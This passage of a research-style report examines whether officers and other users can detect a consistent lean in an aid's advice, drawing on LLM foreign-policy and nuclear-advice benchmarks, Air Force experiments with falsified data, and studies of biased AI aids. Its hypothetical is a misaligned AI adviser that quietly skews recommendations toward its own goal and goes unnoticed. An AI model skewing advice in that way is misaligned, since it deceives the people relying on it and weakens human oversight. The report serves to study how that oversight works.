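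The cases also have to be comparable. Suppose an officer counts every day instead of only the near ties, and road A is the better road on half of the remaining days. The aid then picks road A on 53.3% of all days, and detecting the lean takes about 1,390 days, three times as long as waiting for 153 near ties. The mix of cases can also change. If the enemy mines road B in spring, a sound aid will pick road A more often, and a simple tally will look like evidence of a lean.

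Hospitals have the same problem, because a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) discuss methods that adjust for each patient's risk and add up the results over time, which they consider necessary for rare adverse events. An analyst could do the same for convoys by estimating how likely a sound aid was to pick road A each day, then adding up the differences between those estimates and the real aid's choices. This replaces a single unknown sound rate with a separate one for each day, so it only works if someone can estimate those rates well.

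The formula also assumes that near ties are independent. If the same weather or broken sensor affects a whole week of choices, the officer learns less from that week's seven cases than from seven independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between choices in the same week, the officer needs 2.8 times as many cases, or about 430.

Finally, the officer has to know which lean to look for, since the aid might favour one road, one supplier, one unit or one time of day. An officer who tests 20 possible leans, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm from a sound aid if the tests are independent. A stricter threshold for each test prevents most of these false alarms, but detecting a 60% lean then takes about 330 near ties instead of 153. Healthcare regulators face the problem of testing many possibilities on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for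 healthcare regulation* (2011) discusses monitoring more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths at once, which at a 5% threshold would produce about 10,000 false alarms even if nothing were wrong.

In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six language models play out a maritime crisis ten times in English and ten times in Turkish, and made 12 comparisons between the languages. With ten games per language, a single comparison had about a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, which fell to about 18% after correcting for the 12 comparisons. Mehmetcik therefore treats the comparisons that found no difference as inconclusive. An officer who has looked for a lean in an AI's advice and found none should usually treat that result as inconclusive too.

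### Leans that researchers have measured in AI advice

No officer would ask an AI model the same question thousands of times, but researchers can, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups did so with advice on crises and foreign policy. One result is close to the supply-route example. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight language models, with different countries in the decision-maker's role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the arms control scenarios, the models had to recommend either cooperating with an agreement or refusing. The researchers shuffled the order of the two options every time, so the sound rate for picking the second-listed option is exactly half, which is how often a model would pick it if its answers depended only on the options' content.

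Most of the models leaned towards the second-listed option. The last column applies the formula above to each lean.

| Model | Share of answers choosing the second-listed option | Answers needed to detect the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.3% | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 109 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 59.4% | 174 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.7% | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.5% | About 2,500 |
| GLM-4.7 | 51.0% | About 14,600 |

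With about 6,700 answers from each model, the researchers could confirm even DeepSeek's lean but could not distinguish GLM's from chance. An officer who saw only 15 of GPT-5.2's answers, and objected if 12 or more were the second-listed option, would have detected its lean about 12% of the time.

Jensen and colleagues don't consider these leans a major concern, which is reasonable for their own results because shuffling the options cancels the effect. But a planning tool that always listed the more cautious option first would turn a preference for the second option into a preference for the riskier one. Nothing suggests that the models chose the second option to pursue a goal, so the lean, though real, isn't evidence of misalignment.

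Differences in a model's advice to different countries matter more for policy and are harder to interpret. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, an earlier benchmark by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), swapped countries in and out of 400 scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. At least two reviewers checked each scenario, partly to ensure every option was reasonable. In scenarios with a choice between force and no force, three of the seven models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or the United Kingdom, while none of the seven did when advising China, India or Russia. The results were much the same when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank behind the benchmark,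 reports a lean in the same direction in eight models.

A British official who used one of these models would have had little chance of noticing the lean. Each recommendation was defensible, and the lean shows only when the recommendations are compared with the advice the same model gives to Beijing or Moscow, which the official would never see.

The direction of the lean also depends on the question. In the nuclear benchmark, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of escalation answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, the lowest rate of the nine nuclear-armed states. Someone who read only the 2025 results might have tested for a lean towards American escalation and missed this one. The benchmarks used different models and different options, so the results don't contradict each other.

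It is unclear whether either difference is a skew. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences may be strategically appropriate, since states such as Pakistan threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. They write that calling a difference a bias would require a neutral reference point. That reference point is the same as the sound rate.

One possible reference point is what countries have done. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, used UN Security Council records. In one test, four language models voted on 66 rejected draft resolutions in the role of each permanent member, and the researchers compared these votes with the real ones. Across the five tests, the models tended to portray China and Russia as more opposed than the baselines implied, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France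 as more supportive.

The voting record is a good standard for predicting how a country will vote, but a weaker one for judging advice, because a country's past votes don't show how it should have voted. The choice of baseline also matters in another test, in which Choi and colleagues told the models that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution that had actually passed, and asked which member it was. They counted a concentration of answers on Russia as bias. But Russia has used its veto more than any other member, so a well-informed person with no other information might give the same answer.

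Researchers don't need a sound rate if they ask about matched cases, which differ only in something that shouldn't matter. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,600 pairs of descriptions of violations of international law. Each pair swapped the aggressor and the victim, so the correct legal analysis should be the same for both versions. Another AI model scored how unequally each pair of answers treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less equally than fictional or uncontested pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

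The controls matter because models rarely give the same answer twice. Rewording the opening sentence without changing the countries also produced differences between answers. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added 1.24 points to that baseline, and swapping the control countries added 0.57. So part of the apparent unequal treatment of a particular country is ordinary inconsistency. Some of the rest came from models that refused to answer, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

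The language of the question is another thing that shouldn't affect the advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Someone could detect this difference in 60 runs, but only by asking in both languages. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language, so comparing languages would not have revealed their lean toward launching.

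## Did Air Force personnel notice data that had been falsified on purpose?

Between about 1998 and 2008, US Air Force officers and university researchers studied information that had been falsified on purpose. They imagined an enemy who breaks into a military network and, instead of shutting it down, secretly changes the data that commanders rely on. Their experiments are the closest military precedent for studying whether officers would notice skewed advice.

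Falsified data was a realistic threat to the Air Force. In one test of its own networks, its specialists got into 46% of those they tried and took full control of 28% of the systems, according to figures cited by Fields (2001) in *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*. Firewalls and intrusion alarms control who enters a network, but they don't check whether a report on it is true. Under American joint doctrine of 1998, users were therefore expected to recognise unexplained changes in a system's content. Autrey (2001) pointed out in *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* that it was uncertain whether they could.

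Fields and Autrey were captains writing master's theses at the Air Force Institute of Technology, a graduate school in Ohio. David Biros, an officer who had written his doctoral dissertation on the same subject, supervised their theses and three others described below. These studies share ideas, simulators and some flaws, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

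### Two aircraft with swapped identities

Fields recruited 56 operators of AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar and direct fighters. In a laptop simulation, each operator used armed drones to defend part of the airspace around a Saudi city against an Iraqi attack. When a drone came close enough to an aircraft to identify it, the screen showed the aircraft as friendly or hostile. The rules let operators shoot at anything shown as hostile without further checks.

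Beforehand, the operators were told that the drone system was 100% accurate in processing and displaying what its sensors picked up. But they were also told that the information travelled over an unclassified network that an enemy could attack, and that the simulation might include such an attack. A Network Security Force was protecting the network, which some operators were told was 90% effective and others 60%. Operators who doubted an identification could message an AWACS aircraft, played by one of the experimenters, to check it.

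Five minutes into the simulation, every operator received a warning that hostile forces had tried to attack the network and that the security force believed it had neutralised the threat. About ten seconds later, two new aircraft appeared. For half of the operators, Fields had swapped their identities, so a friendly aircraft looked hostile and a hostile one looked friendly. Anyone who shot down the disguised friendly aircraft heard an alarm, had to close a warning window and lost 100 points.

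Twenty operators shot down the friendly aircraft. Three doubted its identity, asked the AWACS aircraft and learned what it really was. Fields doesn't state how many operators faced the swapped identities, but his schedule assigned 28 of the 56 to them and he analysed data from 55, so the group had 27 or 28 operators. Between 71% and 74% of them therefore shot down the aircraft, and about 11% checked. The other four or five seem to have done neither.

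This is a very poor result for case-level detection, but the operators had little information to work with. In the group with true identities, a hostile-looking aircraft also appeared just after the same warning, and shooting it was correct. The two situations looked the same on the screen, so an operator could only tell them apart by asking.

Operators lost 5 points for asking, compared with 100 for shooting down a friendly aircraft. Checking was therefore worthwhile if the chance that a hostile-looking aircraft was really friendly exceeded 5%, ignoring the time lost while waiting for a reply. Only one of the 48 aircraft in the simulation was a friendly aircraft disguised as hostile. If more than 20 looked hostile, an operator who checked them all would have lost more points than by shooting down the friendly one. Checking only the aircraft that appeared right after the warning would have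 been worthwhile, but the message discouraged this by suggesting that the danger had passed.

Some operators told Fields afterwards that they had been too busy to ask or had forgotten that they could, so it is hard to say how many of the 20 showed automation bias. An operator could get the contrary evidence by sending one message, but that may not have been practical while steering several drones, refuelling them and watching dozens of aircraft. Still, the experiment shows that a general warning and an available check were not enough to make most trained operators use the check when it mattered.

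Fields also tested whether the falsified data made operators trust the system less, measuring trust by whether they contacted the AWACS aircraft. He found no significant effect, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be large in either direction. His regression gave a coefficient of −9.5 for the attack, with a standard error of 42, when a coefficient of 3 would already mean a twentyfold change in the odds of contacting the aircraft. Standard errors this large often arise when nearly everyone in one group behaved the same way, because the regression then can't estimate the difference between groups.

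### Four false enemies and nobody to ask

Fields ran a second experiment to deal with these problems. He cut the number of aircraft to 23 and looked for a finer measure of trust. The 38 participants were officers, from second lieutenant to colonel, and most worked outside command and control. They defended Taiwan with missile batteries, and before each shot they rated their confidence in the aircraft's identity from 1 to 5. To make the threat more vivid, Fields introduced two assistants as the network's attacker and defender. The assistants then went to the next room and did nothing, but nearly all the officers later said they had believed the assistants were playing those roles.

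In the falsified condition, four friendly aircraft appeared as hostile after the warning. Average confidence was nearly the same as in the other condition (p = 0.97). Fields gives no usable count of how many officers shot at the falsified aircraft. The sentence reporting this count repeats the one from the first experiment, including the number 20, and the printed schedule is also from the first experiment.

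The officers could hardly have caught the false identities in advance. Their task was to compare the symbol on the display with messages from the radar sites, but both showed the four aircraft as hostile, and this time they had no one to ask. They had no evidence that contradicted the display, so following it was not automation bias. They could learn about the falsification only afterwards, when the alarm sounded.

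It is more surprising that the alarms didn't lower confidence in later identifications, but the scoring may explain this. Destroying an enemy earned 160 points at confidence level 5 and 110 at level 4. Destroying a friend cost 500 points at level 5 and 250 at level 4. If p is the chance that an aircraft is hostile, level 5 is the better choice when

160p − 500(1 − p) > 110p − 250(1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 5/6. An officer who suspected that one in ten hostile-looking aircraft was a friend would still have done best to answer 5. Fields recognised that some officers may have played for points instead of treating the scenario as real. He averaged confidence over the whole session, including the aircraft that appeared before the attack, which would have made any later loss of trust look smaller.

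Contrary to Fields's prediction, officers who heard that the network's defender was 97% effective reported lower confidence than those who heard 57%. The evidence is weak (p = 0.08), and with 38 people the difference could easily be chance. Fields suggests that the officers who heard 97% were disappointed when a supposedly excellent safeguard failed. But about half of the officers in the study saw no falsified data, so the safeguard had not failed for them. If disappointment were the cause, the effect should appear only among those who saw falsified data, and Fields does not report that comparison.

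He calls the failure to find any effect of the attacks perhaps the most surprising and disturbing result of the study. He also gives good reasons for caution: the simulators were unfamiliar, participants had at most two hours to learn and use them, and a laboratory is a poor imitation of combat. The first experiment's count of 20 and three is still informative because it records what operators did and doesn't depend on the regression, but the null results on trust are much weaker evidence.

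### An attack that existed only in a briefing

Mark Daly had hoped to alter information during the simulation in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), but his computers weren't powerful enough. Instead, he falsely told some participants that an attack had already happened, and he found that this had a large effect.

The 40 participants were graduate students at the institute and officer cadets from a nearby university. They directed aircraft in a simulated defence of Malta, while software recommended how to use the aircraft. Participants could accept recommendations one at a time, accept all of them with one click, or give orders by hand, which took at least three clicks per aircraft. Half of the participants read that all systems were working. The other half read that an information attack seemed to have targeted the recommendation software, and that tests showed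 its recommendations were about 15% less effective and reliable. Within each half, Daly gave some participants about two and a half times as many aircraft to manage as the others.

The table shows the share of recommendations that each group accepted.

| What the briefing said | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| All systems working | 82% | 84% |
| Attack on the software | 42% | 62% |

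Participants also rated their trust in the software on a six-point scale. The two groups that had read about an attack gave average ratings of 3.5 under the light workload and 3.4 under the heavy one, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 in the groups that had not. Among participants who had read about an attack, the busier ones distrusted the software about as much as the less busy ones but used it more. This is a problem for any plan that relies on making officers suspicious, because suspicious officers may still accept the advice when they are short of time.

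In Daly's figures, workload mattered to people who had reason to doubt the software but made almost no difference to those who believed it was sound. Even for those with reason to doubt it, the difference between 42% and 62% was only just statistically significant, with ten people in each group. Researchers have cited a 2004 article by Biros, Daly and Gregg Gunsch for a broader claim than these figures support, that people with a higher workload rely more on automation.

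These results don't measure detection, because every group used the same recommendation software and nobody had tampered with it. The briefing could only change how readily people rejected recommendations (their criterion), and it changed this a great deal. If 15 out of 100 recommendations had been bad, and participants had accepted 42 without being able to tell sound from bad, they would have rejected about nine bad recommendations and 49 sound ones. Whether that would have helped depends on how well they could do the job by hand. Daly noted that an enemy could exploit this reaction, since even a false belief that someone had tampered with a system could slow its users' decisions.

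Daly says that his result contradicts Fields's, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Fields gave everyone the same reassuring warning and then falsified the data for half of them. Daly kept the recommendations the same and varied what people read about them. Participants reacted strongly to what they were told about the data but showed no measurable reaction to false data. This pattern is only suggestive, given the size and quality of the studies. If it holds more widely, an officer's suspicion of an AI adviser will depend mostly on whether someone has already warned the officer about it.

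A competent attacker would try to prevent that alarm. Ann Bisantz and colleagues at the State University of New York at Buffalo studied such attacks around 2000, calling the subject aided adversarial decision making. Daly cites their finding that an attack can reduce people's trust in a system, and their use of it, by making the system seem less reliable. Langhals (2001), in *The Affect of Varying Arousal Methods upon Vigilance and Error Detection*, cites the same research for another strategy, in which the attacker alters the information but wants the enemy to keep trusting it. That strategy is closer to skewed advice, which would also work best if the user stayed confident in the aid.

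### Warnings and training

*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005) describes a field experiment with people who relied on computerised data to make decisions. The researchers falsified some data and varied the warnings to test whether warnings help people pick out false data. Some participants received traditional classroom training about manipulated data, some received warnings that the data might be of poor quality, and some received warnings together with just-in-time training, which people get shortly before they need it.

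The classroom training had no effect on detection or false alarms. Warnings raised detection both alone and with just-in-time training, but with the training, participants also reported more sound data as false. Participants who found more of the manipulated data did their tasks more accurately but took longer on each problem. Those who raised more false alarms were less accurate.

At least part of the benefit of the combined treatment probably came from what signal detection theory calls a lower criterion, meaning a greater readiness to call data false, since hits and false alarms rose together. Warnings alone look better, because Biros and colleagues report extra false alarms only for the combination. The warnings may have made people more sensitive to the difference between true and false data, or led them to spend more time checking. But even the best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated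 data, so an attacker could expect about three of every four false entries to go unnoticed.

It is unclear why training worked for Skitka's students but classroom training did not. One difference is that Skitka's students learned about commission errors in the same session in which they had to avoid them. People who take a class and later return to their usual work may not realize that the lesson applies there.

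But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Autrey gave her lesson immediately before the test and it still failed. Her 32 participants, nearly all of them military graduate students, played a version of Fields's air defence simulation twice, for 20 minutes each time. They were to report any discrepancy in the information about an aircraft. The information contained a discrepancy for 21 of the 43 aircraft in the first game and 16 of the 32 in the second.

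Between the games, three of the four groups had a short lesson based on a theory of how people deceive each other in conversation. One group learned to look for contradictions, such as a radar and the network showing different flight paths for the same aircraft. Another learned to count messages, because each aircraft should produce one to three. A third learned both methods, and the fourth had no lesson.

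| Lesson | Discrepancies reported before | Discrepancies reported after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 23.2% |
| Counting messages | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| Finding contradictions | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Both | 21.6% | 17.3% |

No trained group did significantly better than the untrained one. The group that learned to count messages improved by 8.5 percentage points, but the untrained group improved by 7.6 points, so practice explains most of the gain. The group that learned to look for contradictions did worse than the untrained group in the second game. Autrey suggests the lesson may have added to their mental load. But this group had found the same share, 7.6%, before the lesson, so it was probably weaker from the start.

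The experiment was a hard test of the training. Participants answered only slightly more than half of the questions correctly on a quiz about the lesson. The system never acknowledged reports of discrepancies, so some participants thought the button was broken and stopped reporting them. Others ignored the messages and identified enemies by watching their score, which fell by a point for every second that a hostile aircraft stayed in their airspace. That was sensible, but no real headquarters would have such ground-truth feedback.

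Still, participants found fewer than one in five of the discrepancies, even though half of the aircraft had them, participants had been explicitly told to report them, and finding one only required comparing two messages. The group that counted messages found far more discrepancies in the second game than the group that compared their contents. Part of that gap existed before the lessons, but Autrey plausibly explains that people can see at a glance that a message is missing, while they have to read both messages to notice a contradiction. Skewed advice would be even harder to notice, because the messages could be complete, consistent and true.

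Langhals tried to keep operators alert instead of teaching them what to look for. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. He tried to interrupt this decline by repeatedly reminding operators, with varied signals, that someone might have altered the data. The type of signal affected how alert people became, and their age had a smaller effect. Langhals found only moderate support for the claim that the signals kept people vigilant, although the combination of alertness and vigilance had the largest effect on correct detections. Such reminders would at best help an officer examine later recommendations as carefully as the first.

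Feedback is more promising, at least for detecting lies told by people. Knode (2003), in *Perceptions vs Reality*, tested 119 Defense Department personnel on judging deceptive communications, before and after training and feedback. People's confidence in their own ability and their opinion of the training were the strongest predictors of how well they did. Both rose when people learned that they had done well, and both in turn helped later accuracy. Such feedback requires an instructor who knows which messages were deceptive, and users of the supply-route aid would not have one.

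The wider programme also shifted from studying altered data to studying deceptive people. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007) reports on a project that ran from 2001 to 2006 and aimed to combine human detection with automated tools. *The Role of E-Training in Protecting Information Assets Against Deception Attacks* (George, Biros and colleagues, 2008) recommends that organisations teach employees to recognise deceivers' cues, with practice and feedback. Such cues include hesitations and gestures in conversation, but as Autrey observed, a person reading a computer display has no nonverbal cues to go on. A language model's prose might contain cues of its own, but training based on human liars gives little reason to expect officers to recognise them.

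### An intruder's lies and an adviser's lean

In all the experiments with falsified data, somebody knew the truth. An operator who asked about the disguised aircraft learned that it was friendly. When the supply-route aid chooses between nearly equal roads, there is no such answer for an officer to get by asking. Warnings may also lose much of their value for this reason. A warning about data quality prompts people to check facts, and an officer who finds that the aid's travel times are correct may then trust its recommendation more.

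The falsehoods were also too few to form a convincing pattern. Fields's second experiment came closest, because all four false identities showed friends as enemies and were supposedly the work of a single attacker. But a random fault that was equally likely to disguise friends and enemies would produce four errors in that direction one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. Even an officer who counted every error correctly could not have ruled out chance at the usual 5% level. Fields measured confidence in individual identifications, not whether anyone noticed that the errors were all in the same direction.

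Participants could explain false data more easily than officers could explain bad advice from a misaligned AI. The briefings described hostile states or terrorists with skilled hackers, and in Fields's experiments a warning arrived before the false data, so participants who noticed something wrong already had an explanation. An officer who notices a bias in an AI's advice would have no such warning, and after years of training on hackers might well blame an intruder. That mistake could be serious because the remedies differ. Technicians can deal with an intruder by closing the gap and reinstalling a clean copy of the software, but this wouldn't help if the aid acquired its goal in training, because the clean copy would have the same goal.

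In another experiment in the programme, *Task performance under deceptive conditions*, Biros, Hass and colleagues divided 108 participants into teams of three for a cooperative military task. Team members received similar instructions but different goals. The researchers examined how warnings about deception, and the way team members communicated, related to perceived deception and to the team's score. This setup models a misaligned adviser better than one with an intruder does, because the source of the bad information belongs to the team and shares some of the others' goals. The main difference from an AI adviser is that the deceiver was human. People know that colleagues have interests of their own, but they may not think to look for any in a planning tool.

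Earlier research had shown that people trust a system less after it malfunctions by accident. Fields proposed a further experiment to test whether trust falls in the same way after a malfunction someone caused on purpose, or whether it falls further and takes longer to recover. Daly's experiment doesn't settle this, because participants who did not read about an attack read about no failure at all. Acceptance might have fallen just as far if Daly had blamed the same 15% drop on an ordinary software fault.

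Researchers could carry out the proposal by showing two groups identical errors, telling one group that a component had failed and the other that someone had tampered with the system, and recording which later recommendations each group accepted. If the groups behaved alike, identifying the cause of bad advice would matter less, at least for how much an officer relied on the aid afterwards. If people abandoned the aid only when they believed the errors were deliberate, misjudging the cause would be dangerous, because an officer who blamed the supply-route aid's preference on gaps in its map data might report the fault and keep following the recommendations while waiting for an update.

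## Do people notice when an aid's errors all point the same way?

Some civilian experiments resemble skewed advice more closely than the military ones do, because the researchers made the aid's errors all point the same way. People adjust to an alarm that errs in one direction, and most people who work with a biased AI realise that it makes mistakes. Many still follow its biased advice, and some keep making the same mistakes after they stop using it. When an AI adviser has a hidden aim, most people find it helpful and few mention an ulterior motive.

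Pattern-level detection requires people to say which way an aid's errors point, and researchers have rarely measured whether they can. An experiment can show that people changed their behaviour or sensed that the aid was unreliable without showing that they could name the direction of its errors.

### Alarms that mostly miss or mostly cry wolf

A false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong, and a miss is silence when something is. Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" to mean acting on an alert and "reliance" to mean trusting silence, which is narrower than the usual meaning of reliance. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025) gives the example of a smoke detector, where leaving the building when it sounds is compliance and staying when it is silent is reliance. Dixon and Wickens used the distinction in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial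 Vehicle Control* to separate the effects of false alarms from those of misses.

Suppose a collision alarm for drones handles 100 situations, 50 of them dangerous, and gets 30 wrong. If all 30 errors are in the same direction, they reduce the reliability of only one of the alarm's two outputs, either its warnings or its silence.

| The 30 errors | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
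|---|---|---|
| 15 false alarms and 15 misses | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All false alarms | 50 of 80 (63%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| All misses | 20 of 20 (100%) | 50 of 80 (63%) |

A consistent bias is easier to manage than random error once the user knows its direction. Overall accuracy is 70% in every row, but someone who knows that all the errors are misses can act on every alarm without checking it, and check only when the aid is silent. Similarly, an officer who knew that the supply-route aid favoured its own network could accept every recommendation of the other road and scrutinise only the rest.

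In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust in this way. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was right either always or 70% of the time. Some of the less reliable versions were prone to false alarms and others to misses. False alarms usually attract more attention than misses, so the researchers made the two equally noticeable.

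Participants complied less with the aid prone to false alarms and relied less on silence from the aid prone to misses, so their behaviour shifted in the right direction. They also sensed that both aids were unreliable, but their trust ratings fell by about the same amount for each, so researchers could not have told from a trust questionnaire alone which way an aid erred.

The change in behaviour also doesn't show that participants could have named the direction of the errors. Someone who has just responded to several false alarms may hesitate at the next one without thinking that the aid's errors are mostly false alarms. The errors were also frequent, and Yamani describes rates of around 30% as unrealistically high. The supply-route aid's lean is much smaller and produces no recognisable errors.

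When people can easily check each case, the direction of the errors may hardly matter. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put 30 people in a driving simulator. As the automated car approached a foggy crossing, it reported whether there was an obstacle and suggested braking or driving on. Participants had seven seconds to choose. The suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Participants followed 100%, 76% and 52% of them, close to the share that was right, and 98% of their choices were correct, so they seem to have decided by looking at the road. Whether the possible error was a false alarm or a miss made no significant difference to how often they followed the car.

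Average trust was slightly higher when the possible error was a false alarm (3.57 out of 5) than when it was a miss (3.46). This is weak evidence. Li and colleagues report the same test statistic for this difference and for the effect of how they worded the car's reliability, but call only the first significant, so one of the two statistics is probably a misprint. They also describe inconsistently which events included a pedestrian. In any case, participants had no chance to notice that a system's errors all pointed the same way, because the researchers told them before each trial that they were about to use a different system from a different supplier.

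### AI aids with a bias from their data

An AI aid can become biased by its training data without anyone intending it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a tool that diagnosed a common cold, influenza or dengue fever from a list of symptoms. One version learned from equal numbers of cases of each illness. The other learned from data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue, as might happen if someone collected the data during an outbreak, and it diagnosed dengue too often.

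The 46 participants, who lived in the United Kingdom, read that dengue was very rare and that colds were the most common human disease. They judged 60 cases with each tool, diagnosing each one before and after seeing the tool's advice. The researchers chose cases so that each tool was wrong half of the time, so the tools differed in the pattern of their errors but not in the number. The table shows how often, on average, participants changed their first answer.

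| Situation | Balanced tool | Tool biased towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong at first, tool right | 55% | 12% |
| Participant right at first, tool wrong | 42% | 25% |

Participants resisted more of the biased tool's wrong advice, but they also rejected nearly all of its right advice. They were about twice as likely to abandon a right answer when the biased tool was wrong as to correct a wrong answer when the tool was right. So they were more sceptical of the biased tool but worse at telling its good advice from its bad.

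Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants detected the bias and began to disregard the tool's advice. This is plausible because participants knew that dengue was rare and could see that it was odd for a tool to keep diagnosing it. Users of skewed advice usually have no such standard to judge it against. But the researchers inferred detection from behaviour and did not ask participants what they had noticed. Someone who refuses to diagnose dengue in a European patient may just be applying what they have read about the disease, without any opinion about the tool.

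At the same time, the biased tool drew participants' diagnoses towards dengue. Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while the biased tool's advice raised them by about 58%. As participants worked through the cases with the biased tool, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the tool reinforcing base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They added the analysis of changes over time after registering their study plan, so this result is more tentative than the others.

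### Keeping the bias after the aid is gone

If people absorb an aid's bias, they may keep it when they work alone. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* by asking participants to classify tissue images as healthy or diseased, based on whether each had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled each image. It labelled 50 of the 60 images correctly but mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

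Anyone could check the label against the image, and people without the AI got only about 6% of those ten images wrong. In one experiment, people with the AI got 35% wrong. After the researchers switched the AI off, these participants still got 18% of such images wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In another experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% after it was off.

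Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. Participants may have needed time to start paying full attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The researchers also showed participants five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These images had no right answer, and the AI had never labelled them. People who had worked with the AI put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category that its errors favoured, compared with 2.2 among people who had not. A delay in regaining full attention would not explain this difference on its own, so the people who had worked with the AI had probably learned something from it.

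Practice without the AI didn't protect people from its errors. One group first did the task alone and got 7% of the critical images wrong. When the AI began to advise them, they got 37% wrong.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect across several kinds of judgment and several AI systems, including a widely used image generator. People who repeatedly interacted with a biased system became more biased themselves.

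A later study with 243 participants, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), compared people who had the AI with people who never did, and asked the first group what they had noticed. This time the AI was always wrong about images with 60% dark cells. Before starting, some participants read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

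| Group | Critical images wrong with the AI on | Critical images wrong after the AI was off | Noticed errors by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% | Not applicable |
| Had the AI, no warning | 35% | 24% | 81% |
| Had the AI, with warning | 32% | 15% | 85% |

Most participants sensed that the AI was unreliable, and on average they estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. But people who noticed the errors still followed some of them. In the unwarned group, 19% noticed nothing. Even if they had followed every wrong label, the rest of the group must still have got about a fifth of the critical images wrong.

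The AI's errors all concerned one kind of image, so anyone who noticed this could have avoided them. Vicente and Matute asked participants whether the AI had made errors and how many, but not which images it got wrong, so nobody knows how many noticed the pattern. Participants' error rates varied widely, possibly because some saw the pattern while others followed the AI almost every time.

The warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, but it seems to have helped people lose the bias afterwards. Warnings had worked better in two earlier experiments in the same paper. In one, participants who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical images, compared with 29% for those who read nothing about its accuracy. Those who read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct made errors on 20%. None of the warnings significantly reduced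 the tendency to extend the AI's bias to the images with no right answer.

An aid's bias could be harder to find once officers have inherited it. If officers who have used the supply-route aid for a year come to prefer the networked road themselves, their choices will match the aid's, and a commander who checks the aid against those choices will find nothing wrong.

### Do professionals do better?

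Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, and few controlled experiments have given professionals AI advice that leans one way. One exception is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, in which Adam and colleagues studied responses to mental health emergencies. According to Vicente and Matute's summary, biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, while people who had no advice made unbiased decisions. This shows that biased advice can change professionals' decisions, but it doesn't show whether they notice the bias.

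Professionals may also doubt an AI and still follow it. Adam and colleagues cite research in which experts had a lower opinion of an AI's advice than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI was right about the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. When its suggestion was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test whether radiologists would notice that an AI's errors all pointed the same way, but even the very experienced ones got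 more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong, although they could check each suggestion against the image.

There is less evidence on whether professionals keep a bias they pick up from an aid. Vicente and Matute mention a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. A single case can't rule out other causes, but it fits the results with volunteers.

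### Assistants and advisers with a hidden aim

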